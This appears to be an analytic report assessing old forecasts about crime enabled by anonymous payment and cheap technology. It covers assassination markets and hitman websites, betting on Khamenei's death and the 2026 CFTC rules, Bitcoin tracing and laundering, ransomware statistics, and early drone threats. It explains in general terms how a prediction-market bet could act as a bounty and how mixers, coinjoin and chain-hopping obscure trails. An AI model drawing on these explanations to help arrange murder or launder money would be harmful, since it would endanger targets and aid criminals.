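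For the few who did want biological weapons, the main obstacle was the difficulty of the work, and efforts to stop them made it harder. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that in Iraq, the Soviet Union and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, the threat of an inspection or a police visit could make people stop work, move equipment or destroy what they had made. Such interruptions tend to damage living material. Even careless policing delayed the cult by more than a year, which suggests that better policing could achieve much more.

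Prevention matters more for nuclear terrorism, because the material exists and terrorists could in principle steal it, but it doesn't fully explain the absence of attacks. Security around the material was at its weakest in the early 1990s, when Aum Shinrikyo had hundreds of millions of dollars, thousands of Russian followers and enough contacts to buy a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union. Aum also wanted nuclear weapons, but its known plan was to buy land in Australia and prospect for uranium. If bomb material had been freely for sale in Russia, as many experts feared, Aum should have found it.

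American and Russian cooperation on securing nuclear material largely stopped in 2014, and the IAEA has recorded no kilogram-sized seizure since. The lack of a disaster doesn't prove that the cooperation was unnecessary, because the locks and fences from the earlier years presumably still work. Those will wear out if nobody maintains them. One theft from a badly guarded site could give a group enough material for a nuclear bomb, which no terrorist has ever had, without any advance in technology. The biological danger is more likely to grow gradually, as more people learn the necessary skills or find someone who will sell them.

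## Whether anonymous payment created a market for murder

Killing one person takes no rare material and little specialised skill. The main problems for someone who wants to pay for a murder are finding a killer and handing over the money without leaving evidence. Timothy May, an American engineer who had retired from the chip maker Intel, thought computers would solve both. In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (1988), he predicted that encryption would let people do business without learning each other's legal names, and that this would lead to "abhorrent markets for assassinations and extortion". He expected ten more years of progress to make the technology affordable and "essentially unstoppable".

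In 1988 May treated anonymous assassination markets as a valid worry that would not stop the technology, but he later became more enthusiastic about them. Reason's *Markets in Assassination?* (2018) quotes him writing in 1994 that most members of Congress had earned the death penalty, and that he would "not be sorry" to see such markets deal with them.

### A prize for guessing the date

Jim Bell, an American anarchist with a grievance about taxes, worked out the details in *Assassination Politics*, an essay from 1995 to 1997. He imagined an organisation that would list hated officials and collect anonymous donations against each name. The money would go to whoever correctly predicted the date of that official's death. Encryption would hide each prediction until the official had died, and digital cash would hide the winner's identity. Such a betting pool is now called an assassination market,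 because a killer could win the money by betting on the day he planned to commit the murder.

Suppose 1,000 people each give $10 to a pool on a healthy official aged 50, so the prize is $10,000. Bell wanted to charge as much as a thousandth of the prize, or $10 here, for each guess at the date of death. The official can expect to live about another 10,000 days, so a random guess has roughly one chance in 10,000 of winning and is worth about $1 on average, far less than its price. But the same guess could be worth nearly $10,000 to someone who plans to kill the official on a particular day.

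Bell thought this arrangement would be legal for everyone except the killer. Donors could say they had only funded a prize for a good prediction, and the organisation wouldn't know whether the winner had done anything wrong. Sukumaran (2004), an Indian air force officer, doubted this in *Cryptology, Digital Assassination and the Terrorism Futures Markets*. Sukumaran noted that a court might treat the prize as an attempt to persuade people to commit murder, and that governments would probably write new laws if the court didn't.

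Bell calculated that if one American in a thousand gave $1, the prize would be $250,000. He doubted that anyone "above the level of county commissioner" would risk staying in office. He also hoped that countries might not need armies, because people could pay for the deaths of hostile foreign leaders in the same way.

### Why the prize doesn't work

The pool pays for a correct date, whether or not the winner caused the death. This works only while the target is healthy, because otherwise the donors could end up rewarding people for predicting a natural death. At Bell's price, random guesses become profitable once the chance of dying on any given day rises above one in 1,000, or about 31 per cent within a year. A doctor or relative could do better still.

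A killer has the opposite problem, because the prize is lost if the official changes plans and the killer strikes a day late. Bell saw the lack of proof as an advantage, since nobody could show that the winner was the murderer, but it also means that a murderer who predicted the wrong date has no claim to the money.

The killer also has to take all the risk first and then rely on an anonymous operator to pay. Sukumaran pointed out that Bell never specified who would run the organisation, although the scheme depended on its staff being honest. Bell answered that honest organisations would drive out dishonest ones. But an operator who kept a 10 per cent commission on a $75,000 prize would make $7,500 by paying the winner and $75,000 by disappearing. Honesty would be worthwhile only if the operator expected at least nine more prizes of that size. A murder market might wait years for its first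 killing, so it would struggle to build a reputation through many small sales, as an online drug seller can.

Donors have little reason to give much, because each can leave the cost to others and a single $10 donation hardly changes what happens to the official. Disliking a politician is also very different from paying for a murder.

Where people can buy and sell their bets, they can profit more easily, and with much less danger, by starting a rumour than by killing someone. In *Trump Jr.-advised prediction markets invite bets on president's demise* (2025), the technology writer Molly White describes a weekend when rumours spread that President Trump had died. On Kalshi, an American exchange for bets on real events, one contract paid out if JD Vance stopped being vice-president, as he would if he became president. Its price rose from about 6 per cent to above 15. Anyone who bought before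 the rumours and sold at the top more than doubled their money, although Trump was alive.

Finally, an operator has to advertise the prize to attract a killer, which also warns the target and the police. Bell's scheme hid the payment but not the killing. Bell noted that police solve most murders through witnesses or an earlier relationship between killer and victim. A stranger who kills for a prize has no such relationship, but there may still be witnesses, and hated officials tend to have bodyguards.

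### The 2013 site and the 2018 bets

Bitcoin, which appeared in 2009, gave Bell's followers a form of digital cash that ordinary people could use. In 2013 someone using the name Kuwabatake Sanjuro opened a website called Assassination Market. According to Euronews' *Bitcoin assassination market targets include Bernanke and Obama* (2013), correctly predicting the date of a target's death was supposed to prove that the winner was responsible, though Bell had understood that a correct prediction does not prove this.

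Usborne (2013) reported in *Bitcoin* that Sanjuro wanted to destroy "all governments, everywhere" and predicted that the killings could stop once "a few politicians" had died. According to OCCRP's *“Dark Web” Site Aims to Finance Assassinations*, the site accepted politicians, bureaucrats, regulators and lobbyists as targets but turned down requests to target the singer Justin Bieber and doctors who performed abortions.

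The largest prize was 124.14 bitcoins, then worth about $75,000, for the death of Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve. President Obama and Keith Alexander, the director of the National Security Agency, were also on the list. All three were still alive when Reason checked in 2018. Usborne had suggested that the site might simply be a way to steal bitcoins from gullible people.

The size of the prize doesn't fully explain the failure. Studies of ordinary contract killings put the average price between about $11,000 and $18,000, so $75,000 was generous for a murder, though not if the target had bodyguards. By July 2018 bitcoin's price had risen so much that 124 bitcoins were worth just over $1 million. If Sanjuro still had the coins, a potential killer had to trust an anonymous stranger to hand over $1 million voluntarily.

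Augur, which opened in July 2018, was meant to remove the need for that trust. Its programs ran on Ethereum, a computer network that no single company controls, and they held the stakes and paid the winners automatically. Anyone could create a bet, and users called reporters decided what had happened. Within two weeks people were offering bets on the deaths of politicians, businesspeople and celebrities.

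CoinDesk's *The First Augur Assassination Markets Have Arrived* explains how such a bet could become a bounty. Someone who wants a public figure dead stakes a large sum on that person surviving, and a killer takes the other side and wins the stake if the target dies. No donation is necessary, and both people look like ordinary gamblers.

Hardly any Augur users bet on deaths. CryptoCoin.News' *Betting On Death* found that the highest stake was $147.19, on whether the actress Betty White would die. The only other death bet with any money on it was $4.22 on a character in the television series *Game of Thrones*. Vice found dozens of trades on whether Trump would die that year, but few or none on most of the others. Reason reports that one person had placed the Trump bet, apparently as a joke after a discussion on Twitter. Augur's users were willing to bet on other things, since they had nearly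 $1.5 million staked on more than 600 markets at the time.

Augur also didn't completely remove the need for trust. Its reporters could declare a bet invalid, and many users seemed to think that paying for murder was wrong, so a killer had to worry that strangers would vote to cancel the winnings. Not everyone was anonymous, either. A person close to Augur told CoinDesk that one death bet had been created with money from a large cryptocurrency exchange, and that investigators could almost certainly identify its creator.

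Sukumaran correctly predicted in 2004 that Bell's scheme would end up as little more than a curiosity, but his reason was partly wrong. He expected governments to suppress it. Both of these attempts opened publicly, but they attracted very little money and no known killer.

### Websites that offered hitmen

Other websites offered murder for a fee, without betting. Roddy and Holt studied 24 of them between August 2018 and September 2019 for *An Assessment of Hitmen and Contracted Violence Providers Operating Online* (2020). Twenty were on the dark web, which users can reach only with special software that hides their location, and four were on the ordinary internet.

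The sellers worked hard to look professional. Eleven claimed a military background and seven claimed links to the mafia or other criminals. Their terms were less impressive:

- 18 wanted at least some of the money in advance
- 9 offered escrow, in which a third party is supposed to hold the money until the job is done
- 5 offered to prove afterwards that the victim was dead
- 3 described circumstances in which a customer could get money back

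Escrow does not protect the buyer if the seller also controls the escrow service. One site compared its escrow to a safe with two keys, one of which the site kept.

Seven sites listed a price for a cheap killing, with an average of $23,302. Roddy and Holt conclude that killings arranged online cost more than those arranged in person, perhaps because customers pay extra for anonymity. The evidence for this is thin, because a single price of $77,117 pulls up the average. The median is $12,500, well within the range for ordinary contract killings. Four sites listed prices for killing a politician, with an average of $212,500, nearly three times the prize on Bernanke.

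Roddy and Holt dispute press reports that all such advertisements are fake. They argue that the sellers took steps to appear legitimate, but a competent fraudster would do the same. Roddy and Holt collected advertisements and did not test whether any seller ever hurt anyone, so their study can't show whether the advertisements were genuine. They acknowledge that a very high price may be a sign of fraud, as it is in markets for stolen personal data.

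Besa Mafia is the best-documented fraud of this kind. The dark-web site claimed to have Albanian gangsters on call, took bitcoin for murders and never arranged one. Its operator gave impatient customers excuses and asked them for more money. Although the site was supposed to protect its customers, a hacker published its orders and messages in 2016, including the names of intended victims. Investigators later used data from the site and its successors to warn people and identify buyers, and courts convicted some of the buyers.

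The market lacked sellers, but it had real customers, and at least one of them was determined enough to kill. Stephen Allwine, who worked in computing in Minnesota, paid the fraudulent Besa Mafia site thousands of dollars to have his wife Amy killed. The FBI warned her that someone had ordered her death, but did not know who. In November 2016 he shot her himself and tried to make it look like suicide. A jury convicted him of murder in 2018.

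Roddy and Holt's review of research on ordinary contract killing finds that customers usually ask a friend to find a killer, or approach someone they already know or someone with a reputation for violence. Most of the killers they hire are amateurs. In Australia, most customers paid in full before the killing, presumably because they trusted the person they were paying. Anonymity makes it harder for the police to connect the customer to the killer, but it also removes the customer's reason to trust the killer to do the job.

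### Teenagers and recruiters

Europol, the European Union's police agency, uses the term "violence-as-a-service" for violent acts that people pay others, often youngsters recruited online, to commit. In 2025 it set up a taskforce called GRIMM with police from 11 countries. Associated Press' *Europol task force nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads* (2026) reports that the taskforce made 280 arrests in its first year and identified more than 1,400 people linked to such violence.

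The crimes range from assault to murder. Police accuse two minors of causing a series of explosions in Germany in July and August 2025, and a Dutch suspect of being their getaway driver. In January 2026 Swedish police arrested a minor over a shooting outside a prison in the Dutch city of Alphen aan den Rijn. Whoever orders such a crime may therefore be in a different country from both the attacker and the victim, much as May imagined.

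The technology is much more ordinary than anything May or Bell wrote about. Recruiters use social media and messaging apps to find willing young people and tell them what to do, whereas Bell relied on encryption and a prize. A recruiter is also an online version of the friend who knows somebody. Unlike an anonymous website, a gang that regularly needs violence has a reason to pay what it promised, because it will want more recruits next month, and it can threaten anyone who takes the money and does nothing.

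This arrangement is less secret, because teenagers make mistakes and apps keep records, which may be partly why police have identified so many people. The recruiters seem to accept that the attacker will often be caught, as long as the police don't reach the person who gave the order. Bell wanted to protect the killer, who would freely choose to act only if he thought the prize was worth the risk, but a 15-year-old may not judge that risk well.

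The 280 arrests don't measure how common these murders are, because they include drivers and other helpers, cover many crimes short of murder, and depend on how much effort the police put in. One year of results from a new taskforce also can't show how fast the problem is growing, since some of these crimes might previously have been recorded as ordinary gang violence. But even a few confirmed cases are more than the anonymous markets have produced.

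### Betting on Khamenei's removal

By 2026, betting on world events had become a large and mostly legal business. On sites such as Kalshi and Polymarket, a contract typically pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 20 cents implies about a 20 per cent chance. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and an Israeli strike killed the country's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei.

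People traded more than $54 million on Kalshi over when Khamenei would leave office, according to Michigan Public's *Prediction market trader 'Magamyman' made $553,000 on death of Iran's supreme leader* (2026). On Polymarket, they traded about half a billion dollars over when American forces would bomb Iran. A Polymarket account called Magamyman made more than $553,000 from bets on Iran and Khamenei placed shortly before the strike. At least six accounts made more than $1 million within hours by betting that an attack would happen by the date of the strike, according to *Reed & Hickenlooper Urge CFTC to Increase Transparency, Prohibit Wagers on War*, from Senator Jack Reed's office.

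Good timing alone doesn't prove that a trader had secret information, because when thousands of people bet, some will be lucky. *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), by ACDC, a group that studies corruption data, found that in most markets large bets at long odds won about as often as expected. But it also counted $8 billion of trading in the riskiest political categories, where one person or a small group in the armed forces, government or a central bank decides the outcome. There is firmer evidence from an earlier conflict, the 12-day war with Iran in June 2025. In February 2026 Israeli authorities charged two people with using classified information to bet on attacks during that war.

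Polymarket and Kalshi treat death differently. White had already compared their rules in 2025, when both offered bets on whether Trump would leave office. His death would have counted as leaving on Polymarket, while Kalshi would have settled the bet at the last traded price. Kalshi applied the same kind of rule to its bets on Khamenei. It refunded its fees, but customers who thought they had won the full $1 were infuriated.

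Suppose a trader buys a Kalshi contract at 20 cents, and the price rises to 60 cents when the bombing starts. If the leader's death is then confirmed, the trader gets 60 cents, a profit of 40 cents. Under Polymarket's rule, the profit would be 80 cents. The senators complained that many people had profited this way from the hours between the first strikes and the confirmation.

Kalshi's rule does more to discourage a lone assassin than to stop people from profiting from a war. If somebody kills a leader without warning, nothing has pushed the price up beforehand, so a payout at the last price before the news gives the killer little or no profit. In a war, everyone can see the danger growing, so the price rises before the death. But Kalshi doesn't always include the rule. White found it in a bet on whether Lisa Cook would leave the Federal Reserve's board, but not in one on Jerome Powell,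 its chairman.

### Knowing about a killing and causing one

Nobody has shown that a bet caused Khamenei's death. Two governments went to war for their own reasons, and a profit of $553,000 is trivial beside the cost of one day of bombing. A trader who knew about the plan was profiting from a secret, which may be a serious crime. But it differs from an assassination market, in which the victim would have lived if there had been no prize.

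The economist Robin Hanson has used this distinction to argue that people exaggerate the danger. According to Reason, he knew of no case of anyone using financial markets to profit from sabotage, although some people suspected that terrorists had funded the September 2001 attacks by betting against airline shares, and that whoever poisoned Tylenol painkillers in 1982 had bet against the manufacturer. Hanson's work partly inspired a 2003 Pentagon plan for a market in predictions about events such as terrorist attacks. Officials hoped the market would give them early warning, but they cancelled the plan after an outcry in Congress.

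Bets based on secret knowledge could even help the target. The senators worry that a sudden rise in the price of a "strike" contract could warn an enemy of a coming attack, and the same kind of warning would make an assassination harder. Sukumaran thought terrorists might also exploit the Pentagon plan by betting on a false target to distract attention from the real one.

Two of the obstacles that defeated Bell's scheme have nonetheless shrunk since 2018. A killer could have won at most a few hundred dollars on Augur, while the Khamenei contract attracted tens of millions, though no single trader could have won all of that. Large companies now run the betting, and a winner can normally expect them to pay. The danger is greatest where one person, such as a bodyguard, could decide the outcome and where the rules provide full payment for a death. The main remaining obstacles are the target's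 protection, the risk of arrest, rules like Kalshi's and the law.

US law lets the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these exchanges, forbid contracts that involve assassination, terrorism or war if it finds them contrary to the public interest. K&L Gates' *2026 Mid-Year Prediction Market Report* (2026) explains that in 2011 the CFTC banned all such contracts without examining each one. In June 2026 the CFTC proposed to judge them individually instead, and it approved a final version of that proposal on 4 December.

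Under the final rule, the CFTC expects to reject contracts that depend directly on assassination, terrorism or war "in the overwhelming majority of cases", according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). But each review can take 90 days, and if the CFTC issues no order by then, the contract can stay listed. Under the June proposal, an exchange could refuse a request to suspend trading during the review, according to the law firm's report. If that is still true under the final rule, people could bet on an event a few weeks away and collect their winnings before the CFTC decided.

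The old ban covered any contract that "involves, relates to, or references" one of the forbidden subjects. The financial writer Michael Gayed explains in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026) that the new rule covers a contract only if its settlement depends on something that happens in the forbidden activity. That may leave room for bets on whether a leader will leave office, since leaders can also resign or lose an election. The senators had argued that such bets relate to war when only an army could remove the leader, and the narrower wording makes that argument harder. The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication, so not before February 2027. It won't apply to Polymarket's overseas exchange, where the suspicious Khamenei bets took place.

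### A verdict for each forecast

| Forecast | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| May, 1988: anonymous trade makes markets for assassination possible | Too vague to score | Sanjuro's site may count as such a market, or the word may require a killer who gets paid |
| May, 1988: it makes markets for extortion possible | Arrived late | Ransomware became a large business well after the ten years he allowed |
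| Bell, 1995–97: prizes for predicting deaths drive officials from office | Not arrived | No such prize is known to have paid a killer |
| Sanjuro, 2013: a few assassinations bring an era of peace and privacy | Not arrived | The site is not known to have caused any assassination |
| A looser forecast: people use the internet to order violence from strangers | Arrived in another form | Gangs and recruiters use ordinary apps, without an anonymous market |

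Bell set no deadline, but he wrote that encryption and digital cash had already removed the main obstacle, so thirty years is long enough to judge his prediction. The fears about Augur in 2018 and the senators' warning that bets "could create financial incentives" for violence are scenarios rather than forecasts, so the five verdicts don't apply to them. A forecast based on them could be that, by the end of 2030, a court will convict a person of killing someone to win a bet on a public prediction market.

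## What criminals did with cryptocurrency and how police responded

Anonymous payment did not create a working market for murder, but other crimes require less of the people involved. A drug dealer or an extortionist mainly needs a way to collect money that banks can't block and police can't follow. Timothy May promised this too in his 1988 manifesto, where he expected encryption to let people trade illegal goods and to weaken governments' power to tax and regulate.

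In a leaked 2012 assessment, the FBI warned that police would have difficulty "identifying users and obtaining transaction records" when criminals used Bitcoin. *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues, 2013) quotes this assessment and also the European Central Bank, which said it was unknown how far anyone could trace payments to a particular user. The FBI was wrong about the records, because anyone can download records of nearly every Bitcoin payment ever made, but identifying the users is harder.

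### A ledger anyone can read

Computers around the world, rather than a bank, keep copies of Bitcoin's public ledger, the blockchain, which lists the time and amount of each payment and the addresses it came from and went to. An address is a string of about 30 letters and digits, and users can create as many as they like for free. The ledger contains no names, so Bitcoin is pseudonymous, but someone who connects an address to a person can see all the payments to and from that address.

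Having many addresses protects users less than one might expect. Suppose a drug seller has 2 bitcoins at address A, 3 at B and 4 at C.

- The seller pays a bill of 5 bitcoins from A and B together. Spending from an address requires its secret key, so A and B almost certainly have the same owner.
- A customer then sends 1 bitcoin to B, and the seller pays another bill of 5 from B and C together. B and C therefore have the same owner too.
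- A and C never appear in the same payment, but each shares an owner with B, so all three belong to the seller.

Now suppose an undercover officer bought drugs by paying into A, and the coins at C came from an exchange, a company that swaps bitcoins for ordinary money. If the exchange checks its customers' identities, the police can ask it for the seller's name.

Meiklejohn and colleagues tried this on the whole ledger. They made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops, gambling sites and other services, which revealed 1,070 of those services' addresses. One service that promised to launder their bitcoins stole them. The researchers then grouped addresses by shared spending, as in the example, and added a second rule based on change. A Bitcoin user has to spend a received sum whole, like a banknote, and the software usually sends the change to a new address. If only one of the addresses receiving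 a payment is new, it probably belongs to the payer.

The second rule is riskier. About 13 per cent of the links made by its first version looked wrong. The researchers reduced that to 0.17 per cent, but a few false links can join thousands of strangers, and the rule still merged 1.6 million addresses, including those of several unrelated companies, into one imaginary user. They tightened the rule again and used the final version to name the owners of more than 1.8 million addresses, about 15 per cent of all those in the ledger.

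Finally, they followed the money from seven thefts. In six, some of the stolen bitcoins reached known exchanges. The amounts could be small, such as 661 of the 24,078 bitcoins stolen from one company, but a single deposit may be enough to identify a thief. In the seventh, the thief had left most of the money untouched. Meiklejohn and colleagues did not identify any thieves, since that would take a subpoena. They also had much more trouble following thieves who moved the money in complicated ways. They concluded that Bitcoin was, at the time, a poor way to launder large sums.

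Eight years later, *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) still described grouping addresses as "more intuitive than rigorous". The method is good enough to give investigators a lead, but a court should want other evidence too.

### Silk Road and its successors

Silk Road, a dark-web site that sold mostly drugs, opened in 2011. Buyers reached it through software called Tor and paid in bitcoin. On such markets, the site or an escrow service usually holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive, and buyers review the sellers, so sellers have a reputation to protect. *The challenge of decentralized marketplaces* (2017) reports that only 2.2 per cent of transactions on Silk Road were fraudulent.

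Researchers could trace some of the market's finances on the public ledger while the market was still open. Meiklejohn and colleagues linked the market to an address that received 613,326 bitcoins in eight months of 2012 and at its peak held 5 per cent of all bitcoins then in existence. Some observers thought the address belonged instead to the organiser of an investment fraud. After the owner emptied the address, the researchers followed part of the money through 300 small payments, 54 of which went to exchanges.

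The FBI closed Silk Road in 2013 and arrested its founder, Ross Ulbricht. Investigators had found him partly through an old forum post that contained his email address, so they might have caught him even if the currency had been perfectly anonymous.

Other markets quickly took Silk Road's place. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) covers 24 closures between 2011 and 2019. Total trade across the markets recovered in nine days on average, and within three days in half the cases. About two-thirds of the users who moved went to the same surviving market, typically the one with the most trade. Users who moved had a median trading volume about ten times that of users who did not. Police raids caused only 9 of the closures. In 12 others the administrators disappeared with their users' money, and the other 3 markets closed voluntarily.

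The study used data from Chainalysis, a company that sells cryptocurrency tracing and employed some of the researchers. The data cover only bitcoin, so a market that switched to a harder-to-trace currency would appear to shrink. This may partly explain why the trade the researchers measured began to fall at the end of 2018.

More recent seizures seem to have hurt the markets more, without ending the trade. In June 2025 police closed Archetyp, a drug market with more than 600,000 users and at least €250 million in sales since 2020, and arrested its administrator in Barcelona. According to Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), two other big markets shut down soon afterwards, perhaps because their administrators chose to steal users' deposits and close before police caught them. Europol finds that markets now close before they can attract many users, and that users trust them less.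 But BlackOps, a new market, opened in July 2025 with about 42,000 listings and had nearly 64,000 by the end of November. These counts don't measure sales, and a new market may copy or invent some of its listings.

Police have also started to pursue buyers and sellers after a market closes. *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado* (Zorz, 2026) describes an operation in 14 countries that ended in October 2026. The five main markets involved were already offline, and Europol's analysts traced payments that users had made on them. An earlier operation led to 270 arrests, according to The Record's *Global law enforcement arrest 270 tied to dark web drug sales*.

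These numbers are small compared with the markets. Even if all 354 people had used only Archetyp, they would be about one in 1,700 of its users. The risk must be much higher for a large seller, whom police have more reason to look for, than for someone who bought cannabis once. Tracing has therefore made it dangerous to run a market or to sell on one for years, but it has discouraged customers much less, and their demand attracts new sellers.

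### Why ransomware paid

Ransomware was the bigger criminal success. The difficulty of collecting ransoms had held it back, and Bitcoin removed that obstacle because nobody can reverse a payment and the recipient doesn't need a bank account or postal address.

Extortion also avoids the problem of trust that defeated the murder markets, because extortionists collect the money first and victims can only hope they keep their word. Extortionists can also live in a country that won't extradite them, such as Russia, which doesn't extradite its own citizens, whereas drug sellers have to post parcels from somewhere near their customers. Police who trace a ransom may therefore identify the extortionist but be unable to make an arrest.

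This helps explain why extortionists haven't needed untraceable money. *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), by the US Treasury's financial crime office, FinCEN, uses reports the office received from banks and other financial companies. Bitcoin accounted for 97 per cent of the payments in those reports, and Monero, a "privacy coin" that hides its users' transactions, for about 2 per cent. Presumably bitcoin is much easier to buy for a company that needs its computers working again quickly.

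The available total for ransomware payments in 2025 is Chainalysis's estimate of about $820 million, reported in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The shares of victims who paid are also Chainalysis figures, reported in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

| Year | Incidents (FinCEN) | Payments (FinCEN) | Payments (Chainalysis) | Victims who paid (Chainalysis) |
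|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,403 | | | |
| 2022 | 1,206 | About $620 million | | 78.9% |
| 2023 | 1,512 | About $1.1 billion | | 72.2% |
| 2024 | 1,476 | About $734 million | $892 million | 63.8% |
| 2025 | | | $820 million so far | 28.8% |

FinCEN's figures are rough. They leave out unreported incidents and include some attempted payments, and the 2022 amount is calculated from FinCEN's statement that payments rose 77 per cent in 2023. FinCEN also gives two different totals for 2013 to 2021, $2.4 billion and $1.56 billion. Orrick's *FinCEN reports significant increase in ransomware-related BSA filings in 2021* (2022) summarises an earlier count of nearly $1.2 billion for 2021 alone, which can't be compared with the table because it goes by the date of each report.

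Total ransom payments fell by a third in 2024, while incidents fell by only 2 per cent. The median payment fell by 11 per cent, so most of the drop must have come from fewer very large ransoms. American authorities had disrupted ALPHV, the highest-earning group, in December 2023, and with British help disrupted LockBit, the second highest, two months later. Together the two groups had collected almost $650 million of the ransoms in FinCEN's data. Disrupting them seems to have reduced payments, at least for a year.

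It's less clear that payments fell again in 2025. The reported decline of 8 per cent compares the first estimate for 2025, $820 million, with a revised 2024 figure of $892 million. Chainalysis had first put the 2024 figure at $813 million and raised it as it traced more payments. The first estimates for the two years show a rise of about 1 per cent, and Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million.

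The share of victims who pay has probably fallen, though perhaps not by as much as the table suggests, because payments that Chainalysis has yet to find will raise the 2025 figure. Criminals claimed 50 per cent more attacks than in 2024. If both figures are right, about a third fewer victims paid (1.5 × 28.8 / 63.8 ≈ 0.68), and those who did paid more. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,556.

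Victims have good reasons to refuse to pay. A company with backups can restore its own files, and FinCEN found that some criminals demanded more money after the first payment. Gangs have responded by stealing data and threatening to publish it. Backups don't help against that, but a victim who pays gets only a promise that the data will be deleted. Extortionists therefore now face some of the same distrust as the hitman websites. Even so, Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025.

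### Fraud, theft and sanctions

Ransomware gets a lot of attention relative to its size. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports a Chainalysis estimate that criminals laundered more than $82 billion through cryptocurrency in 2025, about a hundred times the ransoms Chainalysis traced. Chinese-language laundering networks handled $16.1 billion of it.

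Chainalysis first estimated that illicit cryptocurrency payments in 2023 totalled $24.2 billion, then raised the figure to $46.1 billion a year later in *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*. Its estimate for a given year grows by an average of 25 per cent between one report and the next, so a fall in the latest year may mean only that the company hasn't finished counting. Marrinan (2026), in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*, explains that tracing companies count only what they are almost certain about, and therefore probably miss a lot. These companies also have a commercial interest in people believing that cryptocurrency crime is large and that tracing works.

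Europol considers online fraud the fastest-growing area of organised crime, and investment fraud involving cryptocurrency especially common. Criminals advertise fake trading sites on large social media platforms, and the victims send the money themselves. The fraudster doesn't need a secret market or much technical skill. He can promise that cryptocurrency makes ordinary people rich quickly, and no bank can reverse a payment made in it.

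The biggest thief of cryptocurrency is the North Korean government. Garcia (2025), in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*, cites Chainalysis's estimate that the country took about $2 billion of the $3.4 billion stolen in 2025. Sanctions cut North Korea off from most of the world's banks, and it has used cryptocurrency to raise money, although May thought the technology would weaken states.

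Other people trying to evade sanctions can avoid bitcoin's large price swings by using stablecoins, tokens whose value a company promises to keep fixed, usually at one dollar. The Senate Banking Committee's *National security advisory open source reporting on risks posed by digital assets* warns of a loophole that could let anyone outside the United States pay sanctioned people in stablecoins instead of dollars. However, stablecoins, unlike bitcoin, leave criminals dependent on a company that can often freeze the coins and that governments can pressure. Tether, one of these companies, has frozen funds linked to scams, terrorist financing and sanctions evasion.

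### Hiding the trail again

Criminals have also adapted to tracing. A mixer pools many people's coins and pays each of them back with somebody else's. Cryptomixer, which opened in 2016, mixed more than €1.3 billion, although Meiklejohn and colleagues had thought in 2013 that mixers were too small to launder thousands of bitcoins. Coinjoin combines several users' coins in a single payment, so investigators can't assume that addresses spending together have one owner. Criminals can also "chain-hop" by moving money rapidly between cryptocurrencies' ledgers, so that investigators have to find the trail again on each one.

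Coinjoin, privacy coins and mixers all have drawbacks. According to Europol, one round of coinjoin can take an hour, and many exchanges have banned privacy coins, which makes them harder to sell. Mixers run on computers that police can seize. When Swiss and German police shut down Cryptomixer in November 2025, they took more than 12 terabytes of data, which may help them identify customers from years before.

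The permanent ledger gives police an advantage they don't have with cash, because a criminal's precautions have to withstand every method investigators invent later as well as those they have now. For example, police reached the users of the five closed markets long after their last purchases. The ledger looks like a lasting obstacle for anyone who lives within reach of a cooperating police force.

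The police response would be much weaker if criminals stopped using traceable currencies. Europol sees ransomware gangs moving towards privacy coins, although Monero has only a 2 per cent share in the American data. Both may be right, because the American data end in 2024 and record what victims paid, while Europol is also describing what gangs do with the money afterwards. Investigators can still see the first payment in bitcoin when gangs launder the money through privacy coins, but they would lose that evidence if most victims started paying in Monero.

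### What became of the forecast

May gave the technology ten years, so the deadline for each part of his forecast was about 1998.

| Part of the forecast | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use untraceable money | Arrived in another form | They mostly use money that police can often trace but can't easily stop |
| People buy illegal goods anonymously online | Arrived late | Silk Road opened in 2011, and closing markets has not ended the trade |
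| Anonymous payment makes extortion profitable | Arrived late | Reported ransomware payments reached about $1.1 billion in 2023 |
| Governments lose control | Not arrived | They regulate exchanges, get companies to freeze funds and arrest people years later |

The last verdict is the most debatable, because governments don't control ransomware gangs in hostile countries. Someone who expected only that some crimes would become harder to punish could claim to have been right, but May hoped for much more. The FBI's narrower warning, that police would have difficulty identifying users, has held up better than its claim about transaction records. Police still have difficulty when a user is careful or lives in a country that won't cooperate with them.

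## Whether cheap drones brought the attacks that were forecast

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Armed forces have flown drones for decades, but before the 2010s few other people could buy one that flew well, so early warnings about terrorist drones mostly concerned light aircraft and cruise missiles. The drones that armed groups now use are mostly small electric machines, many of them designed for photographers and hobbyists. Like the criminals who took up Bitcoin, these groups adopted a product that others had developed for other purposes.

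### Gormley on aircraft built in a garage

Before September 2001, the people who protected the Pentagon worried about light aircraft, because one had crashed at the White House in 1994, but hijackers using an airliner as a missile seemed too strange to be likely. Dennis Gormley, an American missile specialist, thought officials might repeat this mistake. In *Unmanned Air Vehicles as Terror Weapons*, a paper from about 2005, he advised planners not to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable, and examined two kinds of attack that were still unfamiliar.

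One threat was that terrorists would launch a cruise missile at an American city from a merchant ship. Gormley thought no small group could do this unless a government did nearly all the work. Iraq had tried to convert an old anti-ship missile to hit distant targets on land, and even with a state's money and workshops, its engineers expected to need three to five years. Gormley was also unimpressed by a New Zealander who set out in 2003 to build a cruise missile in his garage for under $5,000. The New Zealand government stopped him before he could test it. Anyone could buy the parts, but Gormley argued that making them work together reliably took tacit knowledge.

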